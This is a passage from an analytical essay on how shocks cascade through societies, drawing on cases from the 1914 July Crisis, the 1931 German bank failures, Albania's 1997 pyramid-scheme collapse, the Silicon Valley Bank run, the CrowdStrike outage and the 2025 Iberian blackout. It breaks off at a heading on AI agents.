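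President George W. Bush told Americans in January 2007 that the bombers had meant to provoke the Shia into retaliating, and that "their strategy worked". The figures partly support him. Between the first two periods in the table, the monthly death toll rose by about 30 each month. At that rate, it would have reached about 1,600 by the summer of 2006, but it was over 2,900.

The opposing view is that the civil war had already begun and the bombing only made it obvious. Shia militiamen had entered the police in large numbers during 2005, and bodies with signs of torture were turning up in Baghdad well before February. In November 2005 American soldiers found about 170 prisoners, many of them starved or beaten, in a secret Interior Ministry jail. If sectarian murders were replacing other kinds of killing, total deaths would not show the shift. The monthly toll also did not peak until July,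 which looks more like a self-reinforcing conflict than a single burst of anger.

The two accounts are compatible. In Granovetter's square, one broken window starts a riot only if the crowd is already close to rioting, and in that case another broken window might also have started it. The bombing probably made the escalation faster and larger. It is much less certain that Iraq would have avoided escalation without it, since Zarqawi's group had been attacking Shia for more than two years and would have continued.

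A second, roughly comparable explosion at the same shrine had a very different effect. It destroyed the two remaining minarets on 13 June 2007, and reprisals against Sunni mosques followed, but monthly deaths fell by more than half between July and December. By then there were many more American troops in Baghdad, Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, and the largest Shia militia had declared a ceasefire in August. Many mixed districts had already lost one of their two communities, so fewer people lived near hostile neighbours. These changes came too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed to the fall in deaths.

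Of these four attempts, this one came closest to what its planners wanted. The bombing set off the intended violence, people who hated the bombers spread it, and efforts to contain it failed for more than a year. Iraq Body Count recorded roughly 55,000 civilian deaths in 2006 and 2007, and the International Organization for Migration estimated that about 1.6 million people fled to other parts of the country after the bombing. But the planners did not control the result. Shia militias drove Sunnis out of much of Baghdad, and many of the Sunnis Zarqawi had hoped to lead joined the Americans against his group. The Iraqi state survived, though the group's successor, Islamic State, seized a large part of the country in 2014.

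The shrine attack is also the worst guide to what a planner could do in a peaceful country, because much of what could have contained the violence was already gone. Iraq had been invaded, its army had been dissolved, and its police were taking sides.

### The financial sanctions on Russia

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an influential paper by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how a state could use other countries' dependence against them. Global networks tend to have a few hubs, such as the New York banks that clear dollar payments or SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Few governments can do either, because they need both a hub on their territory and the laws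 and agencies to control it. Farrell and Newman expected countries at risk to try to build routes around the hubs.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies used these powers on one of the world's largest economies. They removed several Russian banks from SWIFT and froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total.

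The freeze was the part most likely to start a cascade. A central bank normally supports its currency by buying it with foreign reserves. If everyone knows that it can't, holders of roubles have a reason to sell before others do, and depositors to withdraw cash before prices rise. A senior American official told reporters that the rouble would fall further, inflation would jump and the central bank would be defenceless. On 1 March the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that the allies would cause the collapse of the Russian economy.

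For about two weeks this looked plausible. Russians queued at cash machines, and the rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar just before the invasion to an official low of 120 on 11 March. The central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent, which gave people a reason to leave their money in the bank. The government made exporters exchange 80 per cent of their foreign earnings for roubles, which sustained demand for the currency. It also limited withdrawals of foreign cash and transfers abroad, and share trading in Moscow stopped for almost a month. By early April the rouble had returned to its pre-invasion level, and at the end of June it traded at about 51 to the dollar, its strongest in seven years.

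These controls were much like Britain's measures of August 1914, which stopped people from pulling their money out until they had less reason to. Russia had also prepared by building its own payment-card system and a domestic alternative to SWIFT after the West imposed milder sanctions in 2014. These systems kept payments inside the country working.

The allies had frozen Russia's savings but left a large gap in their sanctions. Europe depended on Russian gas, so they exempted most energy payments and kept Gazprombank, which handled many of them, connected to SWIFT. Russia's customers kept paying, energy prices soared and Russia's imports shrank. In 2022 its foreign income exceeded its foreign spending by a record amount, well over $200 billion.

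Hardly anyone in Russia could freely buy dollars, so the exchange rate reflected little of the demand for them, and a strong rouble did not prove that the economy was sound. Output is a better measure of the economy's health. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by 1 to 2 per cent and grew the next year, largely because the government spent heavily on the war.

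Some of the officials behind the sanctions had wanted only to make the war more expensive and to deny Russia technology over several years. The evidence on whether the sanctions achieved this is mixed, and lost investment may take a decade to show its full effect. The sanctions did not cause a financial collapse because the damage was contained, even though the attackers controlled the central points of the world's financial system.

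The attackers also bore costs. Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe during 2022, and in August the European benchmark price passed €300 per megawatt-hour, over ten times its early 2021 level. European governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and firms.

### Common causes of failure, and the missing cases

Containment failed in Iraq, as al-Qaeda had hoped. In the other three cases, planners misjudged containment more than anything else. They had studied how the other society depended on trade, factories or reserves, but paid much less attention to how its government would respond after the attack. Harrison (2023) describes modern economies as resilient under attack, and points out that both sides in the First World War looked for ways to avoid a long war of attrition. That wish may explain some of the planners' optimism. A plan for a quick collapse is very attractive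 when the alternative is years of fighting, and its supporters have little reason to look for flaws.

Britain in 1914 and the allies in 2022 also belonged to the systems they attacked. Britain gave way to American cotton growers and its own bankers, and the allies exempted the gas that heated their homes. An attacker who did not care about such losses would be harder to restrain. But Britain and the allies could do so much damage only because they owned or governed the central parts of those systems, which also gave them so much to lose.

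Germany in 1914, Britain in 1940 and Russia in 2022 all knew who was attacking them. That helped their governments justify emergency powers and gave people a reason to put up with rationing or frozen accounts. The Samarra bombing turned people against their neighbours instead, and the violence spread further than in the other cases. The failed attacks may therefore overstate how well a society would cope if it didn't know it was under attack or blamed the wrong people. A finance ministry could still close the banks for four days without knowing who started a run.

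These four cases cannot give a success rate, because evidence of some attempts has survived far better than evidence of others. The British papers survived, but historians still disagree about whether there was a plan. Operation Bernhard, a German scheme to forge British banknotes, was first meant to wreck Britain's currency but ended up paying for spies and supplies. It is well known partly because some of the prisoners who made the notes lived to describe it and divers later recovered forgeries from an Austrian lake.

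Rumours that nobody acted on are mostly missing from the record, so attempts to start a cascade look more successful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups try, three cause great harm, and historians learn of those three and seven of the failures. The recorded success rate would be 30 per cent, while the true rate would be 0.3 per cent.

Investigators may also make the opposite error and mistake a successful secret attempt for an accident caused by bad luck or bad management. Nobody knows how often this has happened, if it ever has. Such an attempt would be easiest to miss in a society that was already weak, because its collapse would have many ordinary explanations.

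A larger sample would help with some of this. Harrison and Stephen Broadberry set out to collect cases of economic warfare from the last three centuries because they thought the literature had concentrated too much on Germany in the two world wars. More cases involving states at war, which leave archives, budgets and memoirs, would improve the evidence about what governments can do to each other but add very little about small groups that worked in secret.

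## Historical cases in which a shock spread without a plan

Governments that tried to break an enemy society have mostly misjudged how well it would contain the damage. Yet some shocks that nobody aimed at a whole society have spread widely. A murder led to a world war, and a fraud led to a government losing control of much of its country. Such cases are good evidence of how far harm can spread between different kinds of institution, but weaker evidence of whether anyone could direct it.

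### From Sarajevo to a world war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. Earlier that morning another member of his group had thrown a bomb, which bounced off the Archduke's car. Officials then changed the route, but apparently nobody told the leading driver, who took the old turning. While the cars were reversing, the Archduke's stopped right in front of Princip.

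Europe's main powers were at war 37 days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. *July Crisis 1914*, by the historian Annika Mombauer in 1914-1918-online, traces the steps. For the first three and a half weeks, almost everything depended on Austria-Hungary and Germany. Leaders in Vienna wanted to crush Serbia, which they blamed for the murder, but they needed German help in case Russia defended it. On 5 July the Kaiser promised them support even if it meant war with Russia, a promise historians call the "blank cheque". Two days later, ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war by making demands that Serbia was almost certain to refuse. They waited until 23 July to deliver the demands, partly because many soldiers were on harvest leave and partly so that the French president would have left a meeting with the Tsar and be at sea.

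| Date | Event | What drove it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands | The German promise |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts almost all of them, but Austria-Hungary breaks off relations | Vienna's decision to have a war |
| 26 July | Russia begins preparing to mobilise | Russian support for Serbia |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Vienna's refusal to negotiate |
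| 30 July | Russia orders its whole army to mobilise | Its army needed longer than Germany's to assemble |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia | A 12-hour German deadline runs out |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France, Russia's ally | A German war plan that began with France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany | The plan's route through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed |

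Before 1914 alliances had generally restrained their members, but in July of that year they made them bolder. Germany's promise of support encouraged Austria-Hungary, and France assured Russia that it would not stand alone. The military plans then made delay risky. German generals meant to defeat France within about six weeks, before Russia could bring up its full strength, so every day of Russian preparation reduced their chances. They had much the same reason to hurry as a depositor who expects a bank run. When the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might stay neutral and wanted to send the army only against Russia, his chief of staff objected that nobody could rearrange the deployment at such short notice.

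The deadlines left little time to contain the crisis through a conference or mediation, as had been done in earlier crises. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, repeatedly proposed these steps, but the German government gave him only half-hearted support and the Austro-Hungarian government gave him none.

Historians still disagree about whether the assassination caused the war or only gave leaders an occasion to start it. In support of the second view, Austria-Hungary's top general had since 1909 regretted a "missed opportunity" to attack Serbia, and Germany's military leaders thought Russia would soon be too strong to beat. Mombauer concludes in 1914-1918-online that leaders in both countries used the murder as a trigger for a war they had long wanted and thought unavoidable. On this view, another incident would probably have led to war too.

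The assassination of Franz Ferdinand was arguably a cause of the war, because the great powers had avoided war several times in the years before and this incident was unusually likely to start one. It won Austria-Hungary sympathy abroad and gave Germany a crisis in which its ally was sure to fight, which the earlier quarrels over Morocco had not. It also removed the archduke, who had opposed a war with Serbia. MacMillan (2014), in *Was World War I Inevitable?*, warns against assuming from the outset that the war was inevitable.

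Historians also disagree about how far the war was unplanned. David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, later wrote that the governments had slid into a war none of them intended. Richard Hamilton and Holger Herwig wrote in 2003 that the evidence strongly contradicts this, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility among all the governments. Most likely, Austria-Hungary's leaders planned a small war and, like Germany's, knowingly risked a large one that nobody had planned.

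Gavrilo Princip certainly did not plan a world war when he killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. He said at his trial that he had killed him because the Archduke's reforms would have stood in the way of a union of the South Slavs. That union came about in 1918, but only after a war that devastated Serbia. The historian John Keiger counts nine million men killed, 30 million injured and four empires destroyed. This may be the most harm ever to follow from so small a trigger. Even so, the dead soldiers were about one in 200 of the people then alive, far below the one in ten that Arnscheidt and colleagues use as a guide to global catastrophe.

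### A failed bank and the Nazi vote

In 1931 the damage from a textile company's losses spread to a bank and then to German politics. The company, Nordwolle, had hidden the losses in a Dutch shell company, and it went bankrupt in June. It owed Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, a sum equal to 80 per cent of the bank's own capital. When the public learned of this debt in July, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, Danatbank and Dresdner Bank failed, and a three-week bank holiday followed. The central bank was short of reserves and tied to the gold standard, and a dispute with France ended any hope of foreign help.

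In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues measured the political effect by comparing 209 German cities. They had no records of individual loans, so they used a handbook of 5,610 companies to identify the bank that paid each company's dividends, which was usually a sign of a long relationship. They counted a city as exposed if Danatbank had a branch there or if companies tied to the bank held an above-average share of local company assets. Just under half of the cities were exposed. They mainly compared the results of the September 1930 election with those of July 1932, the first election after the crisis, and adjusted for population, religion, occupation and province.

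Incomes fell by 7.8 percentage points more in the exposed cities than in other cities, and the average fall across all cities was about 14 per cent. The Nazi vote rose by an extra 2.9 points in the exposed cities, compared with an average gain of 17.2. Chance could account for some of that extra rise, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 1.3 to 4.5 points. Exposed cities had not been moving towards the Nazis any faster than others before the bank failed, which makes it much more likely that the failure was responsible.

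Hardship alone does not seem to explain the votes. Cities exposed to Dresdner Bank lost about as much income as those exposed to Danatbank, but the Nazis gained no extra votes there. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him for the crisis. In cities where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi vote, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere. The 6-point estimate comes from only 44 cities, though a similar gap appears between cities with and without a history of pogroms.

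When Doerr and colleagues removed the part of the effect that ran through local incomes, 2.7 of the 2.9 points remained. This probably understates the role of hardship, because they had income figures only for 1928 and 1934, and the later ones reflect conditions at the end of 1933, when Hitler had been in power for most of a year. Those figures are a poor measure of what people were earning in July 1932, so they explain less of that month's vote than accurate figures would.

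The study's subtitle, *How Failing Banks Paved Hitler's Path to Power*, is a stronger claim than a comparison between cities can support. The Nazis won 37.4 per cent of the national vote in July 1932. Even if the extra 2.9 points had applied in every city and village in Germany, the Nazis would have had 34.5 per cent without them, still far more than any other party. However, the comparison leaves out any effect the crisis had on all cities alike, and people everywhere lived through the bank closures and the deeper slump. The full effect could therefore be much larger than 2.9 points, and Doerr and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure it.

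Hitler's appointment as chancellor depended on President Paul von Hindenburg as well as on votes. Hindenburg refused him in the summer of 1932 but appointed him in January 1933, even though Nazi support had fallen in the November election. As in July 1914, a few powerful people made a choice at a point where the cascade might have stopped.

Joseph Goebbels told Nazi party propagandists to exploit the Danatbank crisis as soon as it broke out, although the party had not caused the bank's failure. To do this, the party needed an organisation, a message and somebody to blame, but it did not need to predict which bank would fail or when. An ambitious group may find it much easier to exploit a crisis in this way than to start a cascade itself.

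### Politics after other financial crises

Germany in 1931 is an extreme case. In *Going to Extremes* (2015), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch collected results from 827 elections in 20 advanced democracies between 1870 and 2014 to find out what usually happens. Their figures for extremist parties begin in 1919 because they found no reliable way to classify earlier parties.

In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent on average, so a share of 10 per cent would rise to about 13 per cent. The far left did not see a similar gain. There was little or no such effect after ordinary recessions, or after slumps of similar depth without a banking crisis.

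*The political aftermath of financial crises*, a column on the same research, reports that anti-government demonstrations almost tripled and violent riots doubled. It suggests that voters may excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock, but blame a banking crisis on bad policy and favouritism, and then watch the government rescue the banks.

Most of the political effects faded slowly after the first five years. Ten years after a crisis, the far-right vote and the size of government majorities were no longer clearly different from normal, and only the increase in the number of parties in parliament seemed to last. So a banking crisis usually strains a democracy for a few years without destroying it. But the average can hide the worst outcomes, because the figures on government majorities leave out elections under dictatorships, including Germany's from 1933 to 1945. A country that stops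 being a democracy therefore drops out of the calculation when the damage is greatest.

### Albania, 1997

A pyramid scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones, so it must eventually fail even if its depositors are patient, unlike the sound bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model. *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000) describes how such schemes grew large enough to help bring down the country's government. Jarvis was an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had been slow to recognise that they were pyramid schemes.

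Albania had been a closed communist country until 1991, and few people there had any experience of markets. A payment between its state banks could take more than two weeks. Companies that borrowed from the public offered interest of 4 or 5 per cent a month. As new schemes competed for money in 1996, rates rose until one scheme was offering to triple deposits in three months. Farmers sold their animals and families sold their homes to invest. By November the schemes owed $1.2 billion, almost half of the country's yearly output. Jarvis later put the debts of the eight main schemes at 64 per cent of output. These eight had about 1.7 million depositors, equal to half the population, though some people probably invested in more than one.

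The first scheme defaulted on 19 November 1996. In January 1997 a larger one, Gjallica, declared bankruptcy, and riots began in the southern city of Vlore, where it was based. By March the government had lost control of the south, most of the army and police had deserted, and rioters were looting the armouries. The government resigned on 8 March. People took almost a million weapons, some of which later reached rebels in neighbouring Kosovo, and about 2,000 people died in a country of 3.3 million.

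The state was already weak before any scheme failed. Many Albanians believed that the ruling party had rigged the election of May 1996. Some of the schemes had paid for posters for the party's candidates, and the prime minister accepted a medal from the largest scheme in the month the collapse began. Depositors who lost their savings therefore had good reason to blame the government, which had little authority left to calm them. As in Germany, the financial loss did the most political harm where people could see someone to hold responsible.

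Foreign help partly contained the crisis. In April the new coalition government invited in an Italian-led force, which helped restore order in the capital and the north. Voters elected a new parliament at the end of June. Foreign accountants took over the schemes, and the IMF and the World Bank helped with money and new laws. Jarvis thinks Albanian officials made their two best decisions early on. They froze about $250 million that two of the schemes held in state banks, so that depositors in those two got back roughly half of what they were owed, and they refused to repay the rest from taxes.

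Albania's output fell by 7 per cent in 1997 and grew by about 8 per cent in 1998, which took it slightly above its 1996 level. Albanian statistics from those years are poor, and they do not count the people who died or were ruined. But although the state lost its army, its police and half its territory in the spring of 1997, an elected government was in control by the end of the year.

### How often societies recover

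Albania recovered unusually fast. Germany did not regain democracy until 1949 in the west and 1990 in the east, and only after foreign armies had destroyed the dictatorship. Austria-Hungary never returned, although most of its people had working governments within a few years. Any rate of recovery therefore depends on whether it is measured for a state, a form of government, an economy or a population.

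Economists have the fullest record of such shocks. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) examined consumption in 24 countries over more than a century that included both world wars and the Great Depression. It found that countries later regained, on average, about half of the consumption they had lost. The rest of the loss lasted, leaving people poorer than they would have been without the disaster, even though most of these countries later became richer than ever.

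Those 24 countries all have good statistics, so the sample leaves out some of the worst cases. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991 and had no permanent replacement until 2012, which shows that a modern state can stay broken for a generation. Yet Somali traders, telephone companies and money-transfer firms kept operating, and aid came in from countries whose institutions were working.

*Goliath's Curse* (2025), by Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, draws on more than 400 societies over about 5,000 years. Kemp argues that societies dominated by a small elite grew fragile as inequality increased, and that many ordinary people were better off after a collapse because they no longer paid taxes to the old rulers and could still feed themselves from the land. He thinks a collapse today would be far worse because most people depend on distant suppliers,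 several states have nuclear weapons, and people could not escape to somewhere outside a global system.

The closest ancient parallel to an interconnected world is the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC, where several kingdoms that traded with each other fell within a few decades. Eric Cline describes the aftermath in *After 1177 B.C.* (2024). The Hittite empire disappeared and the Greeks lost the use of writing for centuries, but Egypt survived in a weaker form and the Phoenician cities prospered. Archaeologists suspect some mixture of drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion and broken trade, so this is a poor example of a small trigger, but it does suggest that some connected societies can survive when others collapse together.

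Kemp's warning about the present rests on how today's world differs from earlier ones, since no global industrial society has ever collapsed. The argument is reasonable, and the modern cases support part of it. Albania recovered with help from Italian soldiers and foreign money, and outside armies ended the Nazi dictatorship. If the same cascade had disabled the rescuers, the people in those countries would have had to manage alone, and modern recoveries would be a poor guide to how well they would do. But no modern cascade on record has gone that far. Even the Second World War, which killed more than 60 million people, roughly 3 per cent of the world's population, left large parts of the world able to help rebuild the rest.

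### Hindsight and the crises that fizzled out

Once a chain of events has run its course, it is easy to think that it had to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis becomes a general war only if seven decisions in a row go the wrong way, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so once the earlier ones have. The chance of war is:

0.8⁷ ≈ 21 per cent

A historian who goes through the seven decisions afterwards will find none of them surprising, and may conclude that the war was bound to happen, although four such crises in five would have ended peacefully. Now suppose that a decade brings four separate crises of this kind. The chance that at least one leads to war is:

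1 − 0.79⁴ ≈ 61 per cent

The same numbers can therefore support both sides of the argument about Sarajevo. Saving the Archduke would have prevented the war of August 1914, and Europe would still have faced a serious risk of another war. But real crises are not independent. Settling one can make the next less dangerous, or more dangerous if one side feels it missed its chance, as some in Vienna did after 1909.

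Crises that fizzled out often go unrecorded, as failed plots do, though avoided wars at least leave telegrams and minutes. Funke and colleagues partly solve this problem by including every systemic banking crisis they could find in their 20 countries, whatever happened next. But a run that officials stopped on its first day never became a systemic crisis, so their figures describe what happens after containment has failed once. They do not give the chance that a run on one bank will change an election.

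Doerr and colleagues could compare exposed cities with unexposed ones, but nobody can observe what would have happened in Europe in 1914 if Franz Ferdinand's driver had taken the right road. For Albania, the best comparison is with other countries whose pyramid schemes failed. Russia's MMM and Romania's Caritas both collapsed in the mid-1990s after taking money from millions of people, and both governments stayed in office. Both schemes were much smaller than Albania's relative to the national economy, so it is unclear whether Albania fared worse because its people lost more money or because its state was weak.

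## Present-day banks, markets and shared software

Recent disruptions have left better records than most historical crises. Payment systems, stock exchanges and power grids log events second by second, so researchers can measure how fast a shock spread and work out what stopped it, even if it lasted only a few minutes.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2022 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Federal insurance covered only the first $250,000 of each customer's deposits, so more than nine-tenths of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Michael Barr (2023), in *Bank Oversight*, called the bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". Barr was then in charge of supervision at the Federal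 Reserve, the US central bank. Federal Reserve staff had found faults at Silicon Valley Bank but had not grasped how vulnerable it was.

| March 2023 | Events |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital |
| Thursday 9 | Depositors withdraw about $42 billion |
| Friday 10 | The bank expects to lose another $100 billion, and regulators close it; five banks suffer runs |
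| Sunday 12 | Signature Bank fails; the government guarantees all deposits at both failed banks, and the Federal Reserve offers new loans |
| Monday 13 | Nineteen banks suffer runs |
| Tuesday 14 | The unusual withdrawals stop |

Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023) gives figures for Thursday and Friday that together come to about four-fifths of the deposits the bank held at the end of 2022. Before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its depositors took about ten days to withdraw less than $17 billion. Customers in 2023 could move money by phone, and they were also unusually closely connected. Barr said that venture capital firms and other ties linked them, and that they "essentially acted together".

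The counts of other runs come from *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024), which used records of payments between more than 600 banks. It counted a run when a bank's net payments fell more than five standard deviations below normal. By this measure, 22 banks suffered runs, two of them on both days. The money leaving these banks by wire more than tripled, as did the average payment size, which means that a fairly small number of large depositors withdrew most of the money.

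Most of these runs happened on Monday, after the government announced its guarantee. The guarantee formally covered only the two failed banks, so customers of other banks had to guess whether the government would protect them too. Many evidently withdrew their money without waiting to find out.

Borrowing kept most of the other banks open. Liberty Street Economics' *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024), a summary of the payments study, reports that almost all the banks that suffered runs borrowed cash rather than selling assets in a hurry. In the usual model of a banking panic, such sales lower prices and weaken other banks. The loans came mainly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-backed lenders. Three-quarters of the banks that suffered runs ended the week with more cash than they had at the start.

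As lender of last resort, the Federal Reserve increased lending through its ordinary emergency facility from about $5 billion on 8 March to nearly $153 billion a week later, according to official testimony republished by Compliance Alliance. It also created a new programme that lent against government bonds at their face value instead of their lower market price, so a bank could raise cash without taking the kind of loss that had started the panic. The new programme's loans had reached about $74 billion by 19 April, according to GAO (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. The guarantee and the new loans came on the same evening, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

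The contagion was contained quickly but not completely. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic, another Californian bank, to keep it open. According to Bankrate, First Republic still lost more than $100 billion of deposits in three months. Regulators closed it on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan Chase, at an estimated cost of $13 billion to the deposit insurance fund. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group, attributes the failures of Signature and First Republic to contagion from Silicon Valley Bank.

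On average, the banks that suffered runs had less cash than the others (3.7 per cent of assets against 6.6), less capital and more uninsured deposits, and they were much more likely to be publicly traded. But the two groups overlapped a great deal, and at least a quarter of the banks in each held less than 2 per cent of their assets in cash. Liberty Street Economics concludes that part of the pattern is impossible to predict. A planner with every bank's accounts could have listed the likely victims, but many of the banks listed would not have suffered a run that week.

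### Twitter and the weaker banks

Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called the collapse "the first Twitter fueled bank run". Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, using about 5.4 million tweets that mentioned American banks by their stock-market symbols. They ranked the banks by how much people had tweeted about them in the months before the run, so the run itself could not have affected the ranking. They then compared how badly the banks suffered between 1 and 14 March, using share prices as the measure because detailed deposit figures come out only once a quarter.

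Shares in the most-discussed third of banks fell by an extra 6.6 percentage points, and differences in uninsured deposits and bond losses did not explain the gap. Cookson and colleagues lowered the estimate to 4.3 points in their August 2025 revision of the paper.

The damage fell mainly on banks that were already weak. Among banks with large hidden bond losses and many uninsured deposits, those with the most Twitter activity lost 30 per cent of their market value between 6 and 14 March, while those with little activity lost 15 per cent. The quarterly deposit figures show a similar pattern.

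The 2023 draft found that hostile tweets caused immediate falls in bank shares. The 2025 version finds that attention affected the risk of a run, especially when people shared tweets widely, but hostility did not. This fits Diamond's view that a run needs news that depositors see and believe others have seen too. A widely shared tweet can provide such news whether its tone is calm or angry.

Twitter's effect is hard to isolate. Heavy tweeting in the previous four hours predicted further falls in bank shares, which makes it less likely that people were only commenting on losses that had already happened. However, the link was stronger for banks that start-up founders tweeted about. Twitter may have helped those customers act together, or they might have withdrawn their money just as fast after phoning each other. Twitter seems to have sped up a run that was based on real losses, and the study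 offers little reason to think that tweets alone could bring down a strong bank.

### Market shocks that lasted minutes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund manager started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of share-index futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. Its target was to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

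The Dow Jones index of large American companies had already fallen that day because of worries about Greek debt. It now dropped about 600 points in five minutes, to roughly 9 per cent below the previous day's close. The Chicago exchange where the futures traded then automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. That was long enough for buyers to come back, and futures prices began to rise. Some individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and a few sold for one cent. By about 3 p.m. most prices had recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

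Regulators traced this "flash crash" to the fund manager's program, which nobody had designed to cause one. Five years later, American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to misleading other traders about demand by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He had done this on the day of the crash, but researchers disagree about how much it contributed. He was trying to make a profit rather than cause a crash, and the same trick had no comparable effect on the many other days he used it.

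A false tweet on 23 April 2013 came closer to being a deliberate trigger. Hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500, a broader share index, fell by about 1 per cent in around three minutes, a paper loss of about $136 billion. The agency and the White House denied the story almost at once, and the index had fully recovered within ten minutes of the tweet.

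Both shocks reversed quickly because the companies were worth as much as before. Anyone who bought at the low price could expect a profit, and those purchases pushed prices back up. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, so buyers had no such reason to return. A false story can move market prices even if people who check it disprove it within minutes, but it would have to go undisproved for much longer to do lasting harm.

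Trading halts give people time to do that checking. Under the current American rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have price limits that move with their recent average price. If a share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. The false tweet moved the market far too little to set off a general halt.

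Halts work less well when the bad news is true. The 7 per cent rule stopped American trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and prices kept falling until the Federal Reserve and Congress promised large-scale support. A badly designed halt can speed up the selling. On 1 January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market after a fall of 7 per cent. The two limits were so close that once prices passed the first, investors rushed to sell before they reached the second. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the rule.

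### One faulty update

CrowdStrike is an American company whose security software runs on computers at many large organisations. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash, and crash again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had by then disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers.

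Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters relied on those machines. Airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights that day. Doctors' surgeries in England lost access to patient records, and emergency phone lines failed in several American states. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies directly lost $5.4 billion.

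The fault reached all the computers directly, as a bad update to a shared AI model would in Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, and did not pass from one to another. Withdrawing the update therefore stopped new failures at once. Repair was slower because many of the computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, and technicians had to restart them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent of the affected systems were running again by 25 July.

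Secondary failures varied between organisations. Most airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up with all the changes. Organisations that used other security software or did not run Windows could carry on, and this variety limited the damage, although no regulator had planned it.

### Spain and Portugal without electricity

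At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. Investigators from the association of European grid operators found that the voltage had risen too high. Generators disconnected to prevent damage. This removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. In five seconds, Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, equal to about 60 per cent of its demand.

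Automatic equipment disconnected the power lines to France, so the rest of Europe kept its power, except for part of south-western France, which lost it briefly. Operators then restored the grid in stages, using the same lines, a link to Morocco, and hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power. Portugal's grid was running again around midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning.

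Roughly 55 to 60 million people had lost electricity, and most coped calmly. Tens of thousands of passengers waited in stranded trains. Volunteers directed traffic, neighbours gathered around battery radios, and many city workers walked home. Some people bought candles, bottled water and tinned food, and shops ran out of certain goods, but there was no widespread looting. Spain put 30,000 police on duty. At least seven people died in incidents that officials linked to the blackout, several from household generator fumes.

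Incentives probably explain the contrast with the British petrol queues of 2000 and 2021 better than national character does. A driver who fills up early makes a petrol shortage worse, but buying candles does not worsen a blackout, and complaining about a cancelled flight cannot spread CrowdStrike's fault. Most people in Spain also expected the power to return within hours, and they were right. Hospitals had generators, and mobile phone masts had batteries, although many of the batteries ran out during the afternoon. One calm evening is weak evidence of how the same people would behave after a week without power, when food and fuel would be running short and hoarding would make the shortages worse for everyone else.

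### AI agents and the speed of a run

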